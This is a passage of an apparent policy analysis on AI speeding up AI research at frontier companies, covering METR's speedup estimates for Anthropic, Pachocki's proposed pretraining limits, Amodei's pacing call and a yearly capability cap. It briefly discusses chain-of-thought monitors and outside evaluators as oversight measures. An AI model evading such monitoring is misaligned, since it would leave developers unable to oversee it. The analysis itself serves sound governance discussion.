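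METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers treated the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also pointed out that the index covers work that is easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would exaggerate the speedup, as it can with reasoning models.

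In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by as much. The earlier 20-day project shows how both numbers could be right.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the cuts, saying that revealing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry is reasonable, since DeepSeek's rivals learned a lot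 from its papers. But Anthropic sells AI, so it also has commercial reasons to keep such evidence private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation.

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that revealed the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the company's estimate of its own speedup rose from at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 times when METR included the newest internal models.

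Releasing those three models as soon as they were ready would have shown outsiders the acceleration earlier but done little to reduce it, since Anthropic's researchers would have used the models either way. Serving customers takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments and research agents, so a company that stopped releasing models might speed up its own research, at least until it needed the revenue.

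METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If so, Anthropic failed to notice, even though only it had the evidence at the time.

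### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki is more concerned with AI's search for better pretraining algorithms than with the moment when AI takes over the whole research process. He thinks deep learning could see a sudden run of results, as mathematics did, with an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so an AI system that is good at finding them might find many at once.

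He says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's newest models. He also expects AI to speed up safety research, but not enough to keep pace.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, which Pachocki partly concedes. A proof needs no experiment and can be checked by a computer with little computation, but a change to pretraining may need a large, expensive run before anyone knows whether it works at scale. The agents in the speedrun had to run many experiments, and some could not tell real gains from noise. His argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test on small models, though many of these could still add up to a jump.

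Others expect something similar, based on METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's two estimates that AI is making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, some company will in 2027 have AI researchers so good that it would rather give up its human researchers than the AI ones. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Naam, citing OpenAI's record of real tasks, argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI's gains on work that can be checked will carry over to the messier parts of research. OpenAI's widely varying success rates suggest that so far they have only partly done so.

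### A common limit on pretraining

To work inside the company, a limit has to apply when developers train or first use a model. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared rules for evaluating the next generation of models by the time anyone, including a company's own researchers, first uses them.

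The limits would bind only the developers who accept them, and Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company had kept its promise. The first replies were friendly, but publishing a score commits a company to much less than accepting a limit on it. Microsoft's Suleyman backed OpenAI's openness and published a comparable score, and Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic preferred to track capability tests but had not named one. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December, which may explain its silence. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

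A cap on log-perplexity would not limit gains made after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, scores on the Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a strict cap would reduce a pace of 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

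Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build smarter models without exceeding the training cap, in which case the cap would not stop AI from speeding up AI research, as it was meant to.

They also worry that capability could jump when the cap ended. Companies would still have a reason to look for better pretraining methods, and the unused methods would accumulate. Someone could steal or leak them, or a company could apply them all at once when the rules changed. By the conversion used earlier for efficiency gains, if researchers tripled efficiency in a year but could not use the gains, about four months of frontier progress would be held back. Fivefold growth in compute over the same year would add about six more months, if developers kept buying chips.

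Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They argue that an overhang is harmful on net only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and that developers might lift the limits gradually or never. They would prefer to limit research into pretraining algorithms as well as training runs. This would address the build-up of unused methods, but it would be much harder to check, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, including delaying releases, which leaves companies with stronger models than they have released.

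### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but he set no numerical limit. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The slowdown would be voluntary, so companies that agreed to it could later withdraw.

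The most concrete commitment so far is Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mother Jones reports that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. This would help with jumps that public releases don't reveal, because the evaluators can see a new model before customers do and ask how much it is speeding up research. McCandlish presents METR's 11-week study as an example of what such access can achieve. But detecting an acceleration does not stop it, and the company decides how much of what the evaluators see becomes public.

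Anthropic was careful to state in its filing for the share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes. METR, which was studying the company when Amodei published the essay, found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed.

### A yearly cap on capability

The third idea, a limit on how fast frontier capability grows each year, is older. In a 2023 OpenAI post on governing superintelligence, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company's research, suggested that developers might agree to such a limit. Altman's essay earlier that year had discussed limiting only the growth of training compute. A limit on capability is more ambitious because it would apply whether the growth came from more chips, better data, a new training method or AI systems doing research.

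A limit on how fast capabilities grow needs a measure of capability. Suppose the limit were 10 points a year on the Capabilities Index. A model within the limit could still cross a dangerous threshold, or users could draw out new abilities later. A developer also learns a model's score only by training it, so if a new method unexpectedly added 20 points, the company would find out only after breaking the limit. It could agree not to use the model, but if the rule let it keep improving the model internally, the jump would still happen inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it.

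Unused progress would also build up under an agreement to limit training. If research would allow 16 points a year and the agreement allowed 10, the gap would grow by 6 points a year. After three years, a company that left the agreement could jump 18 points, more than a year's progress at full speed, if it had kept the methods and chips ready. The incentive to leave would grow the longer everyone complied.

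None of the three proposals would directly stop developers who stayed outside the agreement. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a cap that froze the leaders would let some outsiders catch up within months. Outsiders who rely on distillation would then slow down because they would have no better model to copy, but those with their own methods and enough chips could continue, and their next open-weight model would be the most capable in the world. OpenAI's statement *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as self-improving systems come closer. For that to happen, which developers the agreement covers matters more than the measure it uses.
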